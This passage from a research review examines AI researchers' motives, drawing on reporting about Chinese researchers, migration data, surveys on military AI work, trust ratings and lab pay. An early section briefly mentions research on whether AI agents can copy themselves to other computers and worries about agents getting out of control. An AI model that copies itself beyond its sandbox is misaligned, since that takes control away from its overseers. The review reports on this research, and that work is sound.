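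Knight also found people in China less taken with the idea of AGI and more interested in whether a product would be useful. If the first lab to reach AGI could decide the future, coming second would be a disaster, but several companies can sell useful software at the same time. If Knight's impression is right, geopolitical rivalry may motivate Chinese researchers less than the American "heroic narrative" of AGI suggests.

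Safety was a major theme of the conference. Researchers worried about hackers misusing AI agents and about agents getting out of control, and some warned that automated trading could set off a financial crash. One cybersecurity researcher had built a test of how well AI models can hack and wanted American companies to take part, but they were unsure how to do so. The researcher told Knight that American researchers were not allowed to collaborate. Knight also visited a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, quite possibly the same person, who studies whether agents can copy themselves to other computers and wants to work with Americans on the problem.

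This is useful evidence that some Chinese researchers want cooperation, but it doesn't show how many do. Knight did not say how many people were interviewed. Those who attend an international conference and welcome an American reporter are probably friendlier to the United States than the average engineer at a Chinese company.

In September, by contrast, Lin (2026) reported in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic") that China's leading AI companies wanted to overtake the United States whatever the consequences, and that Chinese developers dismissed American alarm as hypocrisy. According to Lin, people in China regard the fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem.

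The two accounts probably differ partly because the reporters describe different people. Lin writes about leading companies and their developers, while the people Knight describes in detail do safety and security research. An engineer could also agree with both groups, by worrying about agents that hack banks while thinking that American executives who warn of catastrophe and keep building are hypocrites. Still, the accounts point in opposite directions on the third step in Thompson's argument, that China won't slow down. Lin's developers would confirm it, while Knight's researchers sound open to an agreement, although neither group decides what the Chinese government does.

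It is also hard to know how freely any of them could speak. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, well-informed people in China generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Chinese Communist Party guidelines, and prominent people may sometimes repeat official messages without agreeing with them. There is more room for real opinions, according to the article, where the leadership has not yet settled on a position.

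Outsiders cannot tell whether the cooperative researchers in Knight's account and the competitive developers in Lin's meant what they said, because both views were politically safe to express in China. In September 2026 the state-run Global Times published Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in which Chinese experts urged the United States to stop seeing technological progress through a "winner-takes-all lens". A researcher who tells a foreign reporter that AI is not a zero-sum game is therefore saying something that state media also print. Talk of overtaking the United States is just as safe, because China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

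The technical worries are more convincing. A researcher doesn't need a political motive to warn that an agent might copy itself across a network. The Fudan professor had also gone to the effort of running experiments on this, rather than only stating the concern.

Chinese researchers in the United States have reasons to be cautious when answering questions about US–China rivalry. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), by Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identify as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey covered university researchers in general, so the share may differ among those who work on AI. The paper also mentions indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, and Chinese engineers' accounts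 of American customs officials confiscating and searching electronic devices. Someone with these experiences might skip a questionnaire about the rivalry, or give the answer least likely to cause trouble. This group experiences the rivalry as government suspicion, which is different from feeling pressure to race or wanting to win.

### Where AI researchers would move

Researchers' plans to move are a useful check on their statements about the rivalry, which are hard to interpret. If people cared mainly about their own country's success, many of those abroad should want to go home. *Skilled and Mobile* reports the answers to three questions about migration that Zhang and colleagues included in their survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. They invited 3,030 people between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 17% completed the questionnaire. Of the 452 respondents whose country of residence the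 team knew, 209 lived in the United States.

The team asked respondents which countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving" to for work or study within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% chose it. The next most popular were the United Kingdom (35%), Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). China was not in the top five, although the team noted its strong performance in AI research and heavy investment.

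China attracted mainly people who had already lived there. Of respondents with a first degree from China, 53% said they might move there. The United States appealed to respondents wherever they had taken their first degree, with between 53% and 84% of each group choosing it. The preference for China among people who had lived there could reflect patriotism, but it could also reflect family, language or old friends. European researchers showed a similar preference for countries near the one where they had studied.

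Respondents also said which factors mattered when they thought about moving, and could choose as many as they liked.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family or other personal relations there | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives to move | 47% |
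| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

Almost all respondents cared about the job. The list of answers did not include a wish to help one's country, so anyone with that motive had to type it into a box marked "other". The closest answer listed was "political climate", which could mean elections, censorship, attitudes to foreigners or science funding. Respondents in Asia chose it less often than those in Europe, but the Asian group was too small and the wording too vague to conclude that national loyalty mattered less to them.

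Respondents complained more about the American immigration system than any other. In the United States, 69% said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom and 29% in Canada. Because visa problems can force researchers to leave a country or keep them from moving to another, where they work doesn't reliably show where they want to work.

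Researchers who expect a country to lead in science may not want to move there. *Skilled and Mobile* cites a 2012 survey of 2,314 *Nature* readers, in which more than 60% expected the best biological and physical science to be happening in China by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there.

### Where Chinese researchers in the United States went

Plans can come to nothing, so it helps to know what people did. Sheehan and Zhuang started with an earlier study by the Paulson Institute, which had picked 175 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019 and traced their 675 authors. Exactly 100 of these authors had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they worked in 2025:

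- 87 were still at American institutions;
- 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities;
- 3 were at institutions in other countries.

With only 100 people, chance alone could move the share who stayed by about seven points in either direction, but the share is close to the historical norm of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate. Few of the 100 left for China between 2019 and 2025, a period of visa restrictions, a pandemic and growing hostility between the two governments.

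The result is roughly consistent with what researchers said in 2019. If 53% of Chinese-educated researchers each had exactly a 25% chance of moving to China within three years, about 13% of the whole group would be expected to go. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 10% went in six years. Saying that a move is possible evidently does not mean that a researcher is close to making one. The groups differ, however, because *Skilled and Mobile* also covered Chinese-educated researchers in Europe and elsewhere, and pandemic travel bans may have stopped some people who had planned to go.

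Sheehan and Zhuang classified people by where their employer is headquartered, not by where they live. A researcher who moved from Google in California to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would still count as working for an American institution. This method tracks whose research these people contribute to, which matters for a contest between companies or countries, but it may miss some people who returned to their home countries.

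Of the 87 who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. More than half of those in companies worked for one of seven very large technology firms. These were mostly good jobs that anyone might want to keep, so staying does not prove loyalty to the United States. Some may hope that the United States wins, others may have children in school there, and some may privately support China.

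The motives of the people who left are just as hard to determine. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. He may have wanted to help China lead, to build a successful company, or to run his own frontier lab, and his move is consistent with all three. Its effect on the rivalry is also mixed, because many American startups now build on Moonshot's models. Sheehan and Zhuang also note that China offered few chances to do leading AI research a decade ago. Now that Chinese companies train frontier models, researchers can do that work after returning home.

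The mobility figures are evidence against the claim that most Chinese researchers in America put China's victory above everything else. If they did, more than a tenth of them should have gone to work for China within six years. The figures are still compatible with a weaker preference for China or the United States, because salaries, families and visas would outweigh it.

The 100 researchers had also already chosen America by 2019, and younger researchers may be choosing differently. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang take this as a sign that more top Chinese researchers are staying in China from the start. Better universities and jobs at home, fear of a hostile reception in America, and national feeling would all encourage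 them to stay, and it is impossible to separate these causes using author counts.

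## Surveys and embedded experiments on military work

Researchers who want their country to come out ahead can work for its armed forces, which is more direct than moving home. Three teams asked technical people about military work between September 2019 and April 2021. Aiken and colleagues at CSET asked about willingness to work on DOD projects, RAND asked about comfort with military uses of AI, and Zhang and colleagues asked about support for others doing military work. All these answers are now more than five years old.

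### Willingness to work on Pentagon projects

Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people, and 160 (4%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. CSET's later comparison gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%. With so few responses, the people who didn't answer could easily hold different views.

In the main result, 38% of the 140 respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with DOD funding, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative, or roughly 53, 54 and 33 people. These figures include 42 people in one pilot version that instead asked how they felt about working on DOD contracts at a company, with no mention of AI. The team combined their answers with the rest.

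Respondents who answered "neutral" are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Some may not care who pays for their work. Others may have wanted to know what the project was before answering, and the experiment later in the questionnaire suggests that this was common.

Respondents were more positive if they had worked for an organisation with DOD funding (especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves), knew more about the DOD, or had high trust in the US government. Neither location nor employer size made a significant difference. In 2020, people in San Francisco, Seattle and Los Angeles were not noticeably less positive than people in Boston, New York and Washington.

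Contact with the DOD may not be what makes people like it, since people who already like it are also more likely to take jobs on its projects. Aiken and colleagues checked federal contract records and found that respondents whose current employer had held a DOD contract since 2015 were no more positive about the DOD than the others. The team's explanation is that many employees of these companies don't know about the contracts or have nothing to do with them.

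Other answers support this. According to the records, 63% of respondents worked at a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015, but only about a quarter said their current employer was such an organisation. Just over half said they had ever worked for one, and for 56% of those it was a past job. Only 17% said they always knew who funded their projects. An engineer who stays at a company with military contracts is not necessarily choosing military work, because she may not know the contracts exist.

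### Reasons for and against

Aiken and colleagues asked twice about reasons to work on a DOD project, first in an open question and then with a list. In the open question, about 65% of respondents gave some form of doing good as the most convincing reason, and 40% gave research and funding opportunities. The 78 people who answered the list question chose interesting problems most often, followed by access to unique resources such as data and computing power. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the DOD.

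The order of the two main reasons thus depends on the format. The team suggests that this may be because the list had no option for advancing science or doing research with wide benefits, so people who had written about these had to choose something else. Or people may think of doing good first, but find the research more attractive once someone reminds them of it. A third possibility is that people would rather write "helping protect my country" than "deep pockets", but are comfortable ticking a box marked "interesting problems".

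The list was also closer to a measure of motivation, because it was about benefits that respondents found "personally compelling". The open question was about the reason they found most convincing, which a committed opponent of military work can name without being motivated by it. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Aiken accepted that some respondents cited patriotism but said that the biggest draw was "cutting-edge research on complex problems".

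Fifty-nine percent wrote that concern about doing harm was the most convincing reason to refuse. Some objected to any involvement in killing, others only to offensive weapons, mass surveillance or poor safety practices. Research constraints, such as limits on publishing and a lack of control over the project, came second. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason to refuse, and only two mentioned the administration then in office.

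When 76 respondents chose from a list of downsides, they most often chose discomfort with how the DOD might use the work. Paperwork, security clearances, small budgets and limits on publishing were also common. Fewer chose negative reactions from peers or low prestige, so the respondents did not see themselves as giving in to colleagues' disapproval, though people rarely admit to that in any survey.

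Supporters and opponents of DOD work had different complaints. Those with negative views overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how the work would be used. Those with positive views were more likely to complain about under-resourced projects and clearance rules, and only one of the 34 disagreed with the DOD's mission. A shorter clearance process might therefore attract people who already favor DOD work, but it would do little to persuade an engineer who thinks the software will help kill people.

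Supporters and opponents alike most often chose a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, from nine factors that might make them more willing to work on a project. Most respondents also said they would be more willing if the money was for basic research only, and just over 40% said the same of defensive applications and of stronger commitments on safety or privacy. Among those with negative views, 45% chose administrative or non-combat work, compared with 25% of those with positive views.

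General promises mattered less to respondents. The DOD had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, just before the survey, but two thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After a chance to read the principles, over half said these made no difference to their willingness, and nearly all the others said they were more willing.

### The experiment on application and scope

Lists of reasons show what people say matters to them, while an embedded experiment can test whether those things change their answers. It randomly assigns people to read different versions of a scenario, so the groups differ only by chance. The CSET experiment had three steps.

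1. Each respondent read about one hypothetical DOD contract, which the researchers assigned at random. Their company had the right expertise and was considering a bid.
2. Respondents rated how willing they were to work on the project.
3. They chose from a list of actions they might take if their employer put in a bid.

Two of the five contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, and two were for augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle. Within each pair, one contract was part of an American effort and the other was part of a joint effort with US allies. The fifth contract was for improving the DOD's back-office operations.

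| Contract | Group size | Very or somewhat willing |
|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction, US | 21 | 86% |
| Weather prediction, with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Soldiers' headsets, US | 19 | 42% |
| Soldiers' headsets, with allies | 27 | About 55% for this group and the next combined |
| Back-office operations | 25 | See above |

Across all five groups, 64% were willing, including 41% who were very willing. The 55% for the last two groups comes from subtracting the other three groups from that total.

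Average willingness was 0.9 points higher for the weather projects than for the headsets, nearly the difference between "somewhat willing" and "very willing". A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but its exact size is much less certain. Between the two American projects, the gap was 44 percentage points (86% against 42%), but with about 20 people in each group, chance could shift it by about 27 points in either direction.

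The weather projects also scored 0.6 points higher than the back-office contract. Back-office work is unlikely to kill anyone either, so respondents seem to have wanted a project that was worthwhile or interesting as well as harmless. Some may also have thought that a more efficient DOD would fight more efficiently.

Working with allies made no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even a true gap of ten or fifteen points between American and allied projects could have gone undetected. The two kinds of application also differed in more than their purpose, so a machine learning specialist might prefer weather data to headsets for technical reasons, regardless of the customer.

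When asked what they would do about the bid, 36% of respondents said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Expressing interest was the most common choice for the weather projects, and avoiding the work was the most common for the headsets. Few respondents chose public protest, speaking out publicly or resigning, even in the headset groups.

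Aiken and colleagues report that most of the actions chosen for the headsets and the back-office work were against the bid. This is partly because the list included seven ways to oppose a bid, from avoiding the project to resigning, and only two ways to support one. Since opponents could choose more actions than supporters, counting actions makes opposition look more widespread than it was.

None of the contracts mentioned a rival. The team could have tested the geopolitical motive by telling some respondents that China was developing the same headset, and race pressure by telling some that a competitor would bid if their own company didn't. The experiment shows that respondents cared about what they would be building, but not whether they would build something they disliked to stay ahead of a rival.

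### Comfort with military uses

RAND's 1,178 respondents, from software companies, defence contractors and computer science alumni, were about 1.1% of the people invited. The DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) paid for the research. *Exploring Views about the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its paperwork for the study, defines the software company group as people who work for specific companies such as Facebook. Before deciding whether to take part, recipients of the invitation in RAND's *Reminder Emails* were told that JAIC funded the study and that it was about ethical issues in the DOD's use of AI.

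RAND described ways in which the US military might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in three main respects:

- how far from the battlefield the AI was;
- how destructive its action was, up to lethal force;
- how closely a human supervised it.

According to CSET's comparison of the two surveys, respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses that were protective or away from the battlefield. These included auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters, organising battlefield supplies and using force to intercept unmanned weapons.

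About a third of respondents from the three Silicon Valley companies, however, were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to RAND key findings reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. CSET reports that 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. The two figures may not cover the same people, but the difference suggests that human oversight matters a great deal to respondents. Many of these engineers appear to accept that armies kill people and to object mainly to a machine making the decision. But AI that recommended lethal force and left the decision to a human also caused significant concern.

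RAND concluded that there was no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the DOD. This fairly describes engineers' comfort with most uses of AI, but it doesn't follow that the DOD could recruit them. An engineer may be glad that the army uses machine learning to predict its fuel needs, yet turn down a job building the system because the problem is dull or because she could not publish the results. A foreign citizen may approve of the same system and be unable to get a security clearance.

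People can also be willing to work on a project that makes them uncomfortable. An engineer who worries about AI in targeting might join a targeting project to make it safer. Nearly half of the CSET respondents who chose from the list of benefits saw influence over the DOD as a reason to take part.

Responses about office work suggest that being comfortable with a military use of AI differs from being willing to work on it. RAND's respondents were comfortable with the DOD using AI to audit its transactions. CSET's respondents were significantly less willing to work on back-office operations than on weather prediction, although both are far from combat. The samples and descriptions differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Comfort is closest to approval, while willingness also depends on pay, interest, career and other motivations. Comfort is therefore weaker evidence that engineers want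 to help their country win, because respondents can approve of a project without being willing to work on it.

### Opposition among conference authors

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a third kind of question. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed *other* researchers in their country developing three applications for its military or intelligence agencies. Each respondent rated two of the three. The team defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

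| Application | People asked | Oppose | Of whom strongly | Neither | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | 74% | 58% | 14% | 7% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 289 | 41% | 20% | 26% | 28% |
| Military logistics | 281 | 14% | 6% | 36% | 44% |

*Shares are of everyone asked. Those missing from each row said they didn't know or skipped the question.*

The pattern matches RAND's. Researchers clearly distinguished between military uses, and opposition to autonomous weapons was about five times as common as opposition to logistics, even though the logistics could include moving weapons. Zhang and colleagues named each respondent's own country in the question, so anyone who believed that their country had to win a military AI race would have had a reason to support the weapons, but only 7% of respondents supported them.

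On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), researchers in industry and academia opposed autonomous weapons almost equally, with averages of −1.29 and −1.31. Industry researchers were somewhat more opposed to surveillance than academics (−0.54 versus −0.19), another sign that they do not simply adopt their employers' interests. Respondents with a first degree from China were less opposed to autonomous weapons than those with one from the United States (−0.89 versus −1.24) and slightly in favour of surveillance work (0.21 versus −0.34), but each Chinese-educated group had only about 40 people.

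Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. People could choose several actions.

| Action | Autonomous weapons (225 opponents) | Surveillance (115) | Logistics (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 62% | 52% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 27% | 18% |
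| Join a public protest | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 36% | 22% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 33% | 25% |

The share who would avoid the project was almost the same for all three applications. Resignation varied much more, from 42% of those who opposed autonomous weapons to 18% (seven people) of those who opposed logistics. Respondents were more willing to take this drastic step over the use that troubled them most, which is some sign that they were not answering at random. Among everyone who answered about autonomous weapons, including those who did not oppose them, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

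This does not mean that a third of a lab's staff would leave, because the answer combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. About 80% of respondents also worked at least partly in academia, where few would ever face the choice. CSET borrowed the list of actions for its own experiment, and resignation was among the least popular. But that experiment included supporters as well as opponents, and it concerned headsets for soldiers, which are very different from autonomous weapons.

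Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision, after the employee protest of 2018, not to renew its contract for Project Maven. Of 453 respondents, 59% supported the decision and 9% opposed it. Given their other answers, many of them might have been less supportive of withdrawing from a logistics contract.

### Trust in companies, militaries and governments

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various organisations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they would trust each to do so in the public interest. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Each respondent rated five organisations, so most of the averages below are based on ratings from 100 to 135 people.

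| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental research body, similar to the physics laboratory CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.05 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 0.88 |
| US military (56 researchers in the US) | 0.73 |
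| Tencent | 0.69 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 |
| Baidu | 0.50 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |
| Chinese military (60 researchers in the US) | 0.30 |

Researchers trusted American institutions more than Chinese ones, but those working in the United States did not trust the American military much. They rated it 0.43 points above the Chinese military and 1.23 points below an international research body, which they rated at 1.96. Moving control of advanced AI from the Chinese to the American military would therefore have raised their trust less than moving it from the American military to an international research body. Because these are average trust ratings, a respondent forced to choose between the two militaries might still have had a very firm preference. But the ratings fit better with wanting shared control than with wanting an American victory.

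Trust in the Chinese government differed greatly by the country of a respondent's first degree. Those with an American degree rated it 0.14, and those with a Chinese degree rated it 1.30. The second figure comes from only 14 people, some of whom may have been wary of criticising the government. They had less reason to be careful about companies, and they rated Tencent 1.59, Google 1.71 and Microsoft 1.90. Overall, they trusted Western technology companies slightly more than Chinese ones. Given these ratings, it would be surprising if they strongly wanted Chinese companies to win.

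The CSET survey found a similar order of trust among 75 American industry employees in 2020. The Chinese government came last, and most respondents did not trust it at all. Only a minority trusted the US government, the US military or US technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three quarters trusted academia and their own employer.

Many employees therefore trusted their own company but not the industry. They cannot all be right, since each trusted employer is part of the industry that the others distrust. This combination of views could encourage racing even without a desire for profit or glory, because an engineer who thinks that her own lab is careful and its competitors are not has a reason to want her lab to be first. CSET did not ask whether employees reasoned this way, and people may simply think well of an employer they have chosen.

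RAND's respondents trusted chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials or heads of federal agencies. This does not necessarily conflict with CSET's result, because an engineer can trust her colleagues and her company's review processes while distrusting its chief executive.

### Patriotism and rivalry as motives

The surveys contain some evidence that people do military work out of patriotism, and rather less that they do it out of rivalry with China. Wanting to protect one's country is different from wanting it to beat China, and someone may work on missile defence for the first reason without caring who trains the best language model.

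In answers to CSET's open question, respondents who wrote about doing good for someone or something in particular named the country more often than the world or science. One respondent wrote about securing the United States against "non-state and state threats", which comes close to mentioning rivalry but could equally refer to terrorism. On the list of benefits, civic duty ranked below interesting problems and access to resources.

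Civic duty was also the only benefit that supporters and opponents of DOD work chose at statistically similar rates. Only 17 opponents answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. If the result is right, a sense of duty to the country does little to distinguish people who would do military work from those who wouldn't. By contrast, half of the supporters and none of the opponents chose advancing the DOD's mission as a benefit.

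The question closest to rivalry was whether an increased threat from foreign adversaries would make people more willing to work for the DOD. This was one of the less popular of the nine factors, and it appealed mostly to people who were already positive about DOD work. Of that group, 40% (about 21 people) chose it, compared with 9% (about three people) of those with negative views.

The wording may have hidden some concern about rivals. Respondents were considering an *increase* in the threat, so someone who already worked on defence because of China might already have been as willing as they could be. "Foreign adversaries" also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a military threat is not the same as a lead in AI.

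More than 75% of the engineers in each of the three populations RAND surveyed regarded China and Russia as serious threats. Nearly 90% of respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from aggression. More than two thirds in each population called cyberattacks a critical threat, ExecutiveGov reports.

These are beliefs about the world, not reasons for taking a job. Many engineers at defence contractors believed that China is a serious threat, but so did many Silicon Valley engineers who had little to do with the military. The two groups differed more clearly in their personal connection to the military, since almost 20% of the contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of those in Silicon Valley. Concern about China may be necessary for a geopolitical motive, but it had not led most of the engineers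 who felt it to do military work.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate the importance of managing 13 issues on a scale from 0 to 3. The risk from US–China competition had the lowest average rating, at 1.77. The next lowest was bias in hiring, at 2.18, while treaties to prevent the misuse of autonomous weapons scored 2.47. Respondents with a first degree from China gave the competition item an average of 2.26, compared with 1.59 among those with one from Europe, although the Chinese-educated group had only 17 people. Members of the American public gave the same item 2.52 in 2018.

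Someone eager to race might also have given the item a low score, because it was about reducing the risks of competition rather than winning. None of the three teams asked directly about wanting to beat China, but patriotism ranked below interesting research when people chose from a list, and foreign threats ranked lower still.

### Evidence since 2021

The job market may matter more than either factor. In March 2023, during large layoffs at technology companies, a Morning Consult poll found that more than a third of tech workers were more likely than a year earlier to work on military projects, according to Axios' *New poll finds tech workers considering defense work amid layoffs* (2023). Fast Company Middle East's *Goodbye Silicon Valley, hello . . . Arlington?* reported from the same poll that nearly half were comfortable with their work being used on the battlefield.

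Both outlets linked the change to the layoffs, and workers who lose their jobs have good reason to consider employers they once ruled out. However, Russia had invaded Ukraine about a year earlier, which may also have improved opinions of defence work. The poll covered the technology industry in general. In Morning Consult's *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs*, these workers were most interested in cloud computing, with AI a little behind, so they should not be taken to represent AI researchers.

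In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to end a $200 million contract. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Anthropic refused to drop two conditions, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The first condition concerns the use that engineers and researchers had objected to most in 2019–2021. The second is harder to compare with researchers' views, because those in Zhang and colleagues' survey were divided over surveillance and were not asked specifically about mass surveillance of their fellow citizens.

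In Change Research's March 2026 poll of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in the dispute. In a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

No comparable survey of frontier lab staff seems to be public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that some staff at OpenAI, Google and other companies backed Anthropic in open letters. Polls of the public cannot substitute for a staff survey, since Americans used to trust the US military far more than AI researchers did. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public rated their trust in it at 1.56 in 2018, while researchers in the United States rated theirs at 0.73 in 2019.

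## Polls and interviews of lab staff on why they join and what pressure they feel

The surveys of what AI researchers want from a job reached people a frontier lab might hire, but probably few who already worked at one. Most evidence from inside the labs comes from confidential interviews, which give more detail but few numbers.

### What AI graduates want from a job

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a CSET survey of people who wrote an AI-related doctoral dissertation at a top-ranked American university between 2014 and 2018. The team found email addresses for 2,325 graduates, and 254 (11%) completed the questionnaire between November 2019 and January 2020. Just over half worked in academia and 38% in the private sector. Respondents rated how important nine factors are in making a job attractive.

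| Factor | Share who called it extremely important |
|---|---|
| Growth opportunities | 64–70% |
| Colleagues and professional culture | 64–70% |
| Ability to pursue research interests | 64–70% |
| Interesting technical challenges | 64–70% |
| Location | About half |
| Salary and benefits | About half |
| Positive social impact | About half |
| Family considerations | Fewer |
| Access to computing power and data | Fewer |

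The list of factors did not include prestige or freedom to publish, and no factor mentioned a rival company or country. Graduates who wanted fame might have rated "growth opportunities" highly, but so might those who wanted a promotion or hoped to learn. The closest factor to freedom to publish was the ability to pursue research interests, which a lab can offer while keeping the results secret.

Respondents also chose up to five factors that had mattered most when they took their first job after the doctorate. Social impact seemed less important in these past decisions than in the ratings of future jobs. Respondents may value a mission in principle but be less willing to give something up for it. The different question formats could also explain the gap, since a factor that many people rate highly can still miss their top five.

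Of the foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% listed salary among their top five considerations and 44% listed immigration. For American citizens, the figures were 41% and zero. Some foreign researchers at American labs may therefore have chosen their employer partly because it could help with a visa.

Respondents found academic jobs most appealing for the colleagues, the technical challenges and the freedom to follow their interests. The main attractions of large companies were pay and access to computing power and data. Respondents cared more about the first group of factors, so universities should have had the advantage.

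### Why researchers leave universities

Universities have lost AI researchers to companies. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on employers and employees to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2015 dollars, annual earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. Top academic pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million. Moves to industry accelerated after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

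Researchers may leave academia for higher salaries, but the cost of doing AI research has also risen. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, says that few academic institutions have been able to afford the fixed costs of AI research since deep learning. Employment records can't show whether a researcher left for the salary, the computers or both.

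Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. If they mainly wanted scientific credit through papers and citations, they would have had a good reason to stay. However, people can also become well known for work on a famous model, and some may have expected their employer to let them publish more than it did.

Pay offers were still rising in 2025. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) described reports that Meta was offering some very experienced researchers seven- to eight-figure salaries. Some new graduates with no professional experience were offered pay that companies used to reserve for directors and executives. These offers show what companies will pay, but they don't show whether researchers join for the money, since someone who accepts might have taken the same job for half as much.

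Some people in industry may also have wanted an academic job and failed to get one. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* questions whether the root cause of universities' shortage of AI teachers is, as commonly believed, that experts prefer better-paid, less restrictive work in companies. A graduate who joined a lab after failing to find a professorship would look the same in the data as one who preferred the lab to a university.

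### Computing power as a reason to move

In the summer of 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about computing power. CSET's *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports the results, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail. The team listed 27,172 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If everyone on both lists got an invitation, about 1.3% completed the survey. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia and 29% (120 people) in industry. The results do not separate frontier lab staff from other industry researchers.

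Most academics did not name computing power as a major reason they might leave for industry. Those who already used a lot of it were more likely to do so, and their work is probably the closest in the sample to that of a frontier lab. Gelles and colleagues note that self-selection may explain some of this, because researchers choose whether to work in fields that need a lot of computing power.

Ninety percent of respondents rated knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing power. These answers fit the graduates' emphasis on colleagues, since a lab with skilled staff is attractive if skill is what limits research. They may also explain why labs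 compete so hard for staff, since hiring a strong team may take it from a rival.

These answers predate ChatGPT. In 2022, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more computing power had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive progress in the next decade. Researchers who have since watched larger models improve may see better access to computing power as a stronger reason to join a lab.

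### How lab staff describe their work

Evidence from lab staff is much less systematic. Gladstone AI, an AI safety company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, has interviewed lab staff for two investigations. The second, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), drew on more than 100 interviews over 12 months with many kinds of specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI labs.

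According to the brothers, many frontier researchers consider their work "a calling rather than a job" and believe they are at the centre of a unique moment in history. The brothers suspect that many of the best would move to a remote, closely guarded site "rather than be left behind". These descriptions come closer to the prestige motive than anything in the career surveys, but researchers could also feel called to cure diseases or make AI safe. The brothers don't say how many researchers spoke this way, and the willingness to move is their own prediction.

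One former OpenAI researcher told the brothers that the company's leaders feared losing "all their power and chance at glory" if they improved security and fell behind in the race to AGI. The researcher said this was a guess about other people's thinking, made without direct knowledge. People who leave a company may also judge its leaders more harshly than those who stay.

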